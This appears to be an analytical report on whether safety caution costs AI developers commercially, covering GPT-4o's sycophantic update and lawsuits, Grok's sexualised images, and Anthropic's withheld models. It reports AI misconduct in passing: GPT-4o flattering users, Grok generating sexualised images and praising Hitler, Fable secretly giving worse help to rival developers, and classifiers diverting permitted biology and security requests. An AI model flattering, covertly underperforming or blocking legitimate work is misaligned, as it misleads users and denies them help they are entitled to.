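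Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it skipped a check to save time. The episode is better evidence of a different commercial pressure, that a product can please customers in the short run because it is less safe. OpenAI was also under strong pressure to fix the problem, because people could see the flattery and complained within days. Removing it did not visibly hurt growth. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and more than 900 million by the following February.

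### The lawsuits

Other alleged harms took much longer to reach the public, because they happened in private conversations. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and Altman. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they claim that Altman moved up GPT-4o's deadline to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible". Adam died about two weeks before the flattering update, so the case concerns GPT-4o as it was before that update.

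Their lawyer also points to a change OpenAI made to its guidance on self-harm shortly before GPT-4o came out. According to TIME, the amended guidance said that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation", while still forbidding it to encourage self-harm. The family sees this as part of the same race to beat Google. But the link between the shortened tests and the death is weaker than it looks, because the tests that staff described to the Post were about catastrophic risks. Another month of testing for bioweapons risks might have revealed nothing about how the model would treat a suicidal teenager.

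Many more suits followed. California's courts have joined a number of them in a single proceeding in San Francisco (Tech Justice Law Project, *Case Update*). In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate case about two deaths (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and their families are also suing. OpenAI has asked a Florida court to throw out a suit over another shooting, at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). On 1 December 2026 families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI would be held legally responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

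Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, accusing it of unfair and deceptive business practices and seeking to hold Altman personally liable. Fortune (2026) reports that several states subpoenaed OpenAI that same month as it prepared to go public. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states also accuse it of moving from one release to the next without enough testing.

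The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also ask the courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI shares human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such an order could set OpenAI back more than a fine, because it would restrict one developer while its rivals carried on.

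OpenAI says its protections for young people lead the industry and that many other AI products lack them. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. OpenAI also says it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". That may reflect a careful firm's interest in common rules, or a wish to draw attention away from its own record.

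| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The April 2025 update flattered users, and some testers had doubts before launch | OpenAI admits it |
| OpenAI tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in about a week | Unnamed insiders told the press; OpenAI denies cutting corners |
| Altman moved GPT-4o's launch forward to beat Google | The Raine family and Florida allege it |
| ChatGPT contributed to suicides and killings | Plaintiffs allege it; OpenAI contests its liability |
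| Executives overrode safety staff who wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker to the authorities | Victims' lawyers allege it; OpenAI disputes it, as OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports |

The suits have cost OpenAI political ground, since nine states now accuse it of breaking the law. It is less clear that they have cost it market ground. OpenAI's run-rate revenue, a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that this was no higher than two months earlier and that the company was running nearly 20 percent below its own quarterly projections. The eight states sued during those two months, but Anthropic and Google were also competing hard for the same customers, and ChatGPT's audience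 kept growing.

### Grok and the sexualised images

xAI had plenty of warning before the scandal of early 2026. In February 2025 its owner, Elon Musk, invited people to share their most "unhinged" sexual content from Grok. By the middle of that year, reporters had found users of his social network, X, getting the chatbot to undress women in photographs. In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI then released sexualised AI companions that users under 18 could reach, as Lawfare recounts. The company's main failing was therefore a lack of safeguards, and more time before launch would have helped only if xAI had used it to add some.

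At the turn of the year, people used Grok on a much larger scale to undress real people in images, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of them of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes those 23,000 as child sexual abuse material. The figure is less exact than this description suggests, because the group scaled it up from 101 such images in a random sample and counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexual.

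Governments reacted faster than they had with ChatGPT. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days, but both restored access within about a month. The European Commission and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened investigations in January. Penalties have been slower. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its investigation in October, and Vergnolle still treated meaningful enforcement by the Commission as uncertain in December. Women targeted by Grok users filed a proposed class action in California, and a judge there has refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

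The scandal did not stop Grok's growth in the United States, at least in January 2026. Its share of daily chatbot app users there rose from 12 percent in December 2025 to 15.2 percent in January, the highest Apptopia had recorded. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) reports a similar rise on another measure, from 14 to 17.8 percent. Grok's share of daily users had already been growing quickly, from 1.6 percent a year earlier, but January's gain was about three times the average monthly gain of 2025. Kantrowitz (2026) notes that downloads surged as the news broke. Some people may have come for the images and others because of the publicity.

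xAI also continued to attract funding and contracts. It announced a $20 billion investment on 6 January, although it must have negotiated most of that before the scandal. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI a month later for about $250 billion, but Musk controlled both companies, so the price is weak evidence of confidence in xAI. The Pentagon, which had little reason to overpay Musk, said in January that it would bring Grok onto its networks.

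xAI restricted the image tool in January, but an investigation in June found that Grok still hosted explicit pictures of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). The most definite legal change came in December 2026, when an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect. It applies to every company, so xAI's careful rivals now have to comply with a rule that followed a scandal they had no part in.

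### When the gains and the penalties arrive

OpenAI gained users and revenue from GPT-4o long before anyone took it to court, as the dates show.

| Date | Months after GPT-4o's launch | ChatGPT's weekly users | Legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 0 | Over 100 million | |
| April 2025 | 11 | 500 million | |
| August 2025 | 15 | | The Raine family sues |
| February 2026 | 21 | Over 900 million | |
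| June 2026 | 25 | | Florida sues |
| August 2026 | 27 | Over 1 billion | |
| October 2026 | 29 | | Eight more states sue |
| November 2026 | 30 | 1.2 billion | |

The table shows how much a company can grow before a court rules on the harm. It doesn't show how much haste contributed, since most of this growth had other causes. The case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, suggests how much longer OpenAI's cases might last. Dozens of states sued Meta in 2023 over harm to young people, and the company settled in August 2026 for $18 billion, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Only nine states have sued OpenAI so far, so it may pay far less, or nothing if it wins.

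Growth also makes a penalty easier to bear if it comes later. Altman reportedly told staff in June 2024, a month after GPT-4o's launch, that OpenAI's run-rate revenue was $3.4 billion. An $18 billion penalty would then have equalled more than five years of revenue and could have ruined the company. At OpenAI's November 2026 run rate, it would equal a little over four months of revenue. An executive choosing a launch date has to weigh next quarter's sales against a penalty that may never come and that the company could probably pay once it had grown.

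A careful rival gets little from such a penalty. The money goes to the states or the victims, and the users the hasty company won can stay with it. The rival benefits only if customers leave over the harm or a court forces the hasty company to slow down. So far, neither has happened to OpenAI or xAI on a scale that shows in their growth.

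## Anthropic holds back a chatbot and wins business customers

In 2022, Anthropic decided to hold back the first version of Claude. That decision is a cleaner test of how caution affects a developer's market position than Google's decision to keep its chatbot from the public, because Google also had a search business to protect. Since then, Anthropic has lagged far behind OpenAI among consumers but overtaken it among businesses. Its executives say that safety helped them win those business customers. If they are right, caution could do a developer no harm, or even help it, in the most lucrative part of the market.

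### The first Claude

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI with six senior colleagues in late 2020, and they founded the company early the next year. By the summer of 2022 it had about 50 employees and had just finished training a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, reports that Amodei knew releasing the chatbot could make the company rich and famous but chose to keep testing it internally. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Anthropic did not release Claude until March 2023.

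Amodei worried about what other companies would do, whereas Google's reviewers had worried about what their chatbot might say to people. In a podcast interview that NDTV reported in 2026, he said Anthropic feared that releasing Claude would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once OpenAI had started the race, he saw no reason to wait. He thinks the world probably gained a few months. It can't have gained much more than three, because ChatGPT came out anyway. Claude then took more than three further months to appear. The fear of starting a race doesn't explain that wait, so some of the delay was probably ordinary preparation or more testing.

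Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. Perrigo estimates that it likely cost the company billions of dollars. Both are guesses, and Amodei has some reason to stress the sacrifice because it supports his company's reputation. Nobody knows how good a chance Anthropic had at the consumer lead. A company of 50 people might have struggled to serve the millions who soon signed up for ChatGPT, and OpenAI, which finished training GPT-4 that August, could have answered an early Claude with a stronger model.

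The gap among consumers was still large three years later. In the Fortune feature *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, Kahn (2025) puts Claude's individual users in the tens of millions, when ChatGPT had 800 million a week. Claude's share of visits to chatbot websites did not reach 10% until 2026. The 2022 delay cannot explain the whole gap, because OpenAI spent those years adding products for the general public, such as a video generator and a shopping feature, while Anthropic concentrated on people who use Claude for work.

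According to Perrigo, many people concerned about AI safety took the decision as a sign that Amodei would put safety ahead of money, and they gave his warnings more weight than similar ones from Altman. This was a modest political gain for Anthropic, and it may have helped with hiring too. Amodei compares the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in game theory in which two people each do better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Anthropic bore the commercial disadvantage of holding back, while any safety benefit was shared by everyone, including OpenAI.

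### Share of business spending

The most widely quoted figures for the business market come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. They cover spending on APIs, which companies use to build AI models into their own software. They exclude ChatGPT subscriptions and products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
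|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12% | 50% | 7% |
| 2024 | 24% | 34% | |
| 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% |

The 2023 and 2025 figures come from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), and the latest from *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026). For the 2025 estimate, Menlo Ventures asked about 500 American decision-makers how much of their AI work they gave to each model, weighted the answers by the size of each company's operations and checked the result against published accounts. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 decision-makers for the 2026 edition, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026).

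OpenAI disputes the reliability of Menlo's numbers, and other surveys rank the companies differently. Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic, put Anthropic first. The venture capital firm a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, found that OpenAI still took about 56 percent of large companies' spending on AI models around the end of 2025. Both firms found that Anthropic was rising, and a16z reported that it had gained more ground since May 2025 than any other frontier developer.

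Payment records depend less than surveys do on which companies are asked. Ramp, which provides company credit cards and invoice services, reported in August 2026 that 43.5 percent of American businesses in its data paid Anthropic and 39.7 percent paid OpenAI, according to 方 (2026), in *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成*. That lead is much narrower than the one Menlo reported. Anthropic trails OpenAI when companies name the main system on which they build AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, found that 33 percent of 162 companies named OpenAI's system and 11 percent named Anthropic's.

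The surveys disagree partly because one measures spending and the other counts companies. Anthropic could be well ahead on spending but only slightly ahead on customers if its customers include the heaviest users, such as companies that write a lot of software with AI. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures support an Anthropic lead in API sales. Kahn reports that in summer 2025 Anthropic told investors it earned $3.1 billion from its API, while OpenAI reported $2.9 billion.

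Judging by Menlo's figures, OpenAI seems to have lost share despite its early start mainly because most of the money arrived later, and much of it went to Anthropic. Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers in the middle of 2025 and found that only 11 percent had changed supplier in the past year, so a company that signs a customer early usually keeps it. But the customers of 2023 were a tiny part of the later market, because business spending on AI grew from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $177 billion a year by September 2026.

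### Revenue and the stock market listing

Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.7 billion, more than in all of 2025, and rose to $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $16.8 billion in the third. *AI company Anthropic files to list shares, heating up race with OpenAI* (2026) reports that run-rate revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, up from $9 billion when 2025 ended, and credits Claude Code for the increase.

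OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion. The two quarterly totals equal annual rates of about $67 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI's run rate had reached about $50 billion by the end of November, so Anthropic overtook a rival that was also growing fast.

Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from about 147 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third, when OpenAI grew by nearly 50 percent. A safety measure may have contributed. When Anthropic released its model Fable, which the US government later suspended for a time, it announced that it would keep records of all use for 30 days, although some business customers had contracts under which it kept none. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, a June 2026 essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, explains that Anthropic considered the records necessary to catch people bypassing the model's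 safeguards. Mowshowitz lists the trouble over data retention among his reasons for the slowdown, but nobody has published figures that separate its effect from those of the other causes.

On 26 October Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the American public. In its opening pages, Anthropic describes safety as part of how the company is built. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and against a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. The founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters. Anthropic's directors may give up profit for safety, and the company presents this to investors as a merit.

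The filing also lists safety among the risks. Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes another warning that the company's stance could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Mowshowitz, who read the whole document closely, thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. In his view, it plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If Anthropic had thought investors would reward such sacrifices, it would have had good reason to advertise them.

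Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The listing raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous stock market listing (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Before ringing the opening bell, Amodei said that AI would turn out very differently if people were "obsessed with safety" than if they paid it little attention (Inquisitr, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

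Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, writes that the share price fell to about $82 and then recovered to more than $110 by 1 December. Some investors had expected a valuation of up to $2 trillion, so the company's unusual structure or its political troubles may have lowered the price. If so, they did not lower it enough to put Anthropic behind OpenAI, whose most recent private target was $1.25 trillion.

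### What business buyers weigh

Anthropic's executives have predicted for years that safety would be profitable. Jack Clark, a co-founder who runs its policy work, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was to show "that a safer technology makes more money". Amodei told Kahn that the company had found "synergies" between its safety research and building models that businesses want, because businesses value trust and reliability.

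The best survey evidence for this comes from Menlo's 2024 report, quoted by Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI. Organisations that moved to a new model most often cited security and safety as a reason (46 percent), followed by price (44 percent), performance (42 percent) and new capabilities (41 percent). The gaps are too small to support a ranking. The top category also combines security with safety, so a bank that cites it may be worried about leaks of customer data rather than whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

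Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that clients in finance and health care pushed Salesforce closer to Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure than its competitors. Salesforce is an investor in Anthropic, but Kahn adds that independent safety tests support the clients' opinion. Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles and uses separate AI models to screen users' requests and Claude's replies for attempts to get around its rules. These safeguards are useful to companies that offer chatbots to customers, because those companies will take the blame if a chatbot produces hate speech or reveals company secrets.

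Other evidence suggests that businesses chose Anthropic for its models' ability, especially at writing computer code. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, buyers consistently chose the most capable models over cheaper and faster ones. The firm attributed Anthropic's rise to the quality of Claude's code, a training method that rewards answers a computer can check, and early work on agents. It did not list safety as a cause. By December 2025 Anthropic had an estimated 54 percent of the market for AI coding, against 21 percent for OpenAI, and Tully and colleagues attribute Anthropic's overall lead to its lead in coding. In 2026 Menlo summed up the market as "money follows capability". Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it would presumably have been happy to credit the company's safety record if the survey had supported that.

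The timing of Anthropic's growth is harder to explain by its reputation for safety. Anthropic was known for caution from the beginning, yet in 2023 it had 12 percent of the market and OpenAI had 50 percent. Its share began to rise after June 2024, when it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at programming. Agents' use of models through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, tripled in the week after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which is too fast for a change in its reputation for safety to explain.

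Companies that explain why they chose Claude mostly describe what it can do. The design company Figma picked it for a tool that turns written instructions into working apps, because its code was "consistently impressive". Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched some features of its office software to Claude because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. The drug maker Novo Nordisk used it to cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 10 minutes.

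| Possible cause | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Clients in finance and health care ask for it; 46% cited security and safety when switching in 2024 | Share stayed low until the models improved |
| Coding ability | Share rose after strong coding models; 54% of the coding market in 2025 | Rivals briefly beat Claude on some coding tests in late 2025 |
| Focus on business | OpenAI put consumers first | OpenAI still had over a million business customers |
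| Amazon's cloud | Amazon invested heavily and sells Claude to its own customers | OpenAI had a similar ally in Microsoft |
| Computing supply | | Anthropic had less than its main rivals and limited its customers' use |
| Price | | Claude cost considerably more than its rivals |

Anthropic's focus on business customers may be a result of its caution. Amodei says that companies that depend on consumers tend to turn to advertising, which rewards them for making their products addictive, and that he prefers the incentives of selling to firms. Losing the consumer market in 2022 may also have pushed Anthropic towards businesses, in which case some of its later revenue offsets that loss. But Amodei told Kahn that the founders had no idea at the start how they would make money, so they may not have planned any of this. Pejic considers putting ordinary users first to be OpenAI's key mistake. If that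 is right, the consumer market Anthropic gave up was worth less than it seemed.

Limited computing power and high prices were handicaps for Anthropic. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, called it "a minor player, comparatively" in computing power. In mid-2025 Anthropic reduced the number of requests that paying subscribers could make. Customers accepted high prices as long as Claude was better. In the 2026 Menlo data, closed models cost an average of $0.70 per million tokens, the small pieces of text that developers charge for, while models that anyone can download cost $0.13. The downloadable models handled 19 percent of the work but earned only 4 percent of the money. Price may matter more in future. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found that 23 percent of companies considered the cost per million tokens when choosing AI infrastructure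 in September 2026, up from 11 percent a month earlier.

This evidence doesn't fully separate the effect of safety from that of quality. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, says customers want to know whether the model does what they asked. Training a model to follow instructions and not invent facts makes it both safer and better at office work. An experiment that offered buyers two equally capable models with different safety records would provide stronger evidence than these surveys. On present evidence, safeguards probably helped Anthropic with regulated industries and did not put off many other customers, while coding ability brought in most of the revenue.

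That result applies only to caution that customers can benefit from. A bank gains from a chatbot that refuses to leak data, but not from a developer's decision to delay a model to avoid starting a race. It may even lose something if the developer insists on keeping records of what the bank's staff ask. Anthropic's sales show that caution that benefits customers can pay for itself. For other kinds of caution, the company's record contains one large loss of uncertain size, in 2022, and one possible small loss, in the third quarter of 2026.

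### Recruitment

Anthropic's focus on safety may also have helped it recruit. Seven more OpenAI employees followed Amodei and his six colleagues soon after they left, when the new company had no product. Leike joined in May 2024 after publicly accusing OpenAI of neglecting safety. Thompson writes that OpenAI was divided in the years after ChatGPT over whether it was a research laboratory or a consumer company, and resolved the conflict "by bleeding huge amounts of talent to Anthropic in particular".

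Anthropic's staff grew quickly.

| Date | Employees |
|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | About 50 |
| Late 2023 | Fewer than 200 |
| Mid-2024 | About 500 |
| December 2025 | About 2,300 |

These numbers show that caution did not stop Anthropic from hiring, but not why people joined. Many of the later recruits were salespeople and support engineers. The prospect of wealth was also a strong attraction by then, since investors valued the company at $183 billion in late 2025 and at eight times as much when it listed a year later. The early departures from OpenAI are better evidence that safety attracted people, because a start-up with no product was an uncertain way to get rich. Even then, safety was not the only motive. One person who spoke with Amodei at the time told Perrigo that Amodei distrusted Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

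Amodei treats hiring as a way to pressure competitors. According to a Fortune headline from 1 December 2026, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why, on the theory that a company tires of hearing the same reason. This would work only if safety is often the reason.

If safety did attract researchers who would otherwise have worked for OpenAI or Google, it also contributed to Claude's coding ability, so safety and ability are not entirely separate causes of Anthropic's success. Thompson takes a similar view. He writes that Anthropic lets researchers build an immensely powerful AI while thinking of themselves as the people who care about its dangers, and that this has united its staff while OpenAI's quarrelled. A few dozen researchers can make a large difference to a model, so recruitment could be the most valuable benefit of Anthropic's reputation. It is also the hardest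 benefit to measure, because nobody can observe what those researchers would have built elsewhere.

### Is Anthropic cautious?

Some critics reject Anthropic as a test case because, they say, it races as hard as anyone, so its success is not evidence of what happens to a careful company. Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public when Anthropic released it in March 2024. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* describes the company as one of the most aggressive developers at the frontier five years after its founding. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power and that its core plan is to have AI improve AI. He also reports that it tells investors it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails, which a company that had accepted the commercial cost of going slowly would not say.

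Amodei replies that nobody can discover the dangers of powerful AI without building and studying it. He also argues that a successful safe company can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its precautions. Anthropic promised in 2023 not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safety measures, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. Dubach objects that this does not prove Anthropic caused the change, because all three companies faced the same pressure from regulators. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Perrigo that such voluntary promises "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic was "under an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and that doing more safety work than other companies made this harder to bear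 (Fortune, 2026).

As critics say, Anthropic has not tested what happens to a developer that stays behind the frontier. If buyers pay for ability above all, such a developer would probably lose most of its business customers. But the industry's usual claim is about smaller differences, such as another month of testing or stricter safeguards. Anthropic has generally been somewhat more careful than OpenAI in these ways, and it still overtook OpenAI in revenue.

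Other critics accept that Anthropic talks about safety more than its rivals but regard the talk as advertising, because customers learn how powerful a model is when a company announces that it is too dangerous to release, as Anthropic did with Mythos in 2026. Thompson sympathises with these cynics but disagrees with them. He thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe that only they take the danger seriously enough, and that this belief leads them to policies that also happen to suit the business. He calls this "the most beautiful coincidence in the world".

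His examples are uncomfortable for Anthropic. Keeping customers' data for 30 days helps the company catch misuse, but it would also provide valuable training material if Anthropic ever dropped its promise not to train on that data. Anthropic also said that Fable would secretly give worse help to anyone using it to develop a competing frontier model. It said this would avoid speeding up less careful developers, and after criticism it agreed to tell users when the restriction applied. A safety measure that hinders competitors does the company's business very little harm, and a firm that adopted only such measures would never face a penalty for caution.

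But Thompson's coincidence does not cover everything Anthropic has done. Holding back Claude in 2022 let a competitor take the consumer market. Amodei says the company's position on chip policy made some of its suppliers "very angry", and its refusal of the Pentagon's terms put government business at risk. Marketing is a poor explanation for these choices, because the likely harm to Anthropic's business was clear when it made them.

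## Anthropic withholds Mythos, and the government suspends its successor

Anthropic had no products on sale when it held back its chatbot in 2022, so nobody can say exactly what it lost. By April 2026, when it held back Claude Mythos Preview, it was a large business with published prices and, soon after, published quarterly accounts. Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that Anthropic let only selected organisations use it. In June the company released an upgraded version with safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Three days later a US government order led it to switch Fable 5 off.

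### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the restricted release on 7 April. It warned that the model might be used for cyberattacks unless software makers could first test it against their own defences, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports. The programme, Project Glasswing, began with 11 outside partners: the cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and Cisco, Apple and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It later added about 150 more in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

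Anthropic paid for much of the early use, promising up to $100 million in usage credits. It also promised to donate $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote. WaveSpeed's *Mythos Pricing and Access*, a vendor's guide, compares this with $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8, the best Claude model then on general sale. Anthropic was letting Google, a direct competitor, use its best model while withholding it from most of its own customers.

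### How long the lead lasted

OpenAI soon had a model about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4 percent of expert-level security tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview and 52.4 percent for the older GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 was also the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, although The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the network had no active defences.

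On 30 April Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already generally available, unlike Mythos, which was restricted to chosen partners. Anthropic's lead in this skill had therefore lasted at most 23 days from the April announcement. Mythos Preview stayed restricted for nine weeks, until Fable came out on 9 June, so for at least 40 days OpenAI sold a comparable model to the public while Anthropic did not.

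But most customers don't buy a model for its hacking skills, and Anthropic's lead in other work seems to have lasted longer. Thompson wrote in Stratechery in June that Fable made GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 feel "small and dumb". By mid-July OpenAI had a stronger competitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Willison thought it had forced Anthropic to change its pricing. The lead lasted about three months by this rougher measure, and Anthropic had its best model on general sale for only about two weeks of that time.

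Anthropic has not published how much revenue it lost over those nine weeks. According to its accounts, it took in about $8 billion in nine weeks at its average rate for the second quarter. Assuming a general release of Mythos would have raised revenue by 5 to 20 percent, Anthropic gave up about $400 million to $1.6 billion. The true figure could be at the low end, because Anthropic was short of computing power and would have had to run Mythos partly on machines already producing revenue from other models.

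Anthropic lost revenue by forgoing these sales, but there is little sign that it lost ground to competitors. Its revenue rose by 144 percent in the quarter in which the restriction began and ended. Some customers may have chosen GPT-5.5 because they couldn't get Mythos, but too few to slow Anthropic's growth noticeably.

### What Fable's safeguards cost users

Anthropic still reserved Mythos 5, an upgrade of Mythos Preview, for approved partners, but it sold the same model to the public as Fable 5. For each million tokens, Fable 5 customers paid $10 for what they sent and $50 for what the model wrote, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered it fit for general sale mainly because of a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier found something suspicious, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice.

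Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. It accepted overly broad classifiers partly because more precise ones would have taken longer to build and delayed the release. In effect, it chose more interruptions for users over more weeks without sales.

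Anthropic's early data showed that Opus took over in less than 5 percent of sessions, but the rate varied widely between users. An accountant might never notice the safeguards, but Anthropic diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist who paid for Fable mostly got Opus. Security professionals had a similar problem, since finding a flaw to repair it looks much like finding one to exploit it.

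The 30-day data rule affected a different group, businesses whose contracts had promised that Anthropic would keep no records. Many of them were in regulated industries. Anthropic argued in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* that some attacks become visible only across many requests, so a system that deletes each exchange at once will miss them. Only approved reviewers could read flagged conversations, and a log recorded every time they did. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* still called the change a huge adjustment because it overrode existing agreements. Customers who refused could keep using older Claude models on the old terms, but they could not use the best model.

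The secret limit on help with building frontier models caused the most anger of any safeguard, though it affected the fewest people. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers called it "secret sabotage" and that Anthropic backed down by 10 June, a day after the launch. Such requests are now openly passed to Opus.

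The secrecy probably did more harm than the limit itself. Any programmer who got a poor answer from Fable, even one among the 99.97 percent, could wonder whether Anthropic had weakened it on purpose. Anthropic removed that doubt by making the limit visible while keeping it in place.

### The export control order

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order that applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Customers could still use its other models.

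The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, had found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic considered the finding minor. It tested eight other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and said all of them could match the most serious result in Amazon's report. It also said government testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. According to Stratechery, White House officials suggested that the company's leaders had been too casual about legitimate security concerns.

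Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, after 19 days, and the company then began restoring it on other firms' cloud services.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that in exchange Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In its own, more specific list, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to share serious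 findings quickly, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

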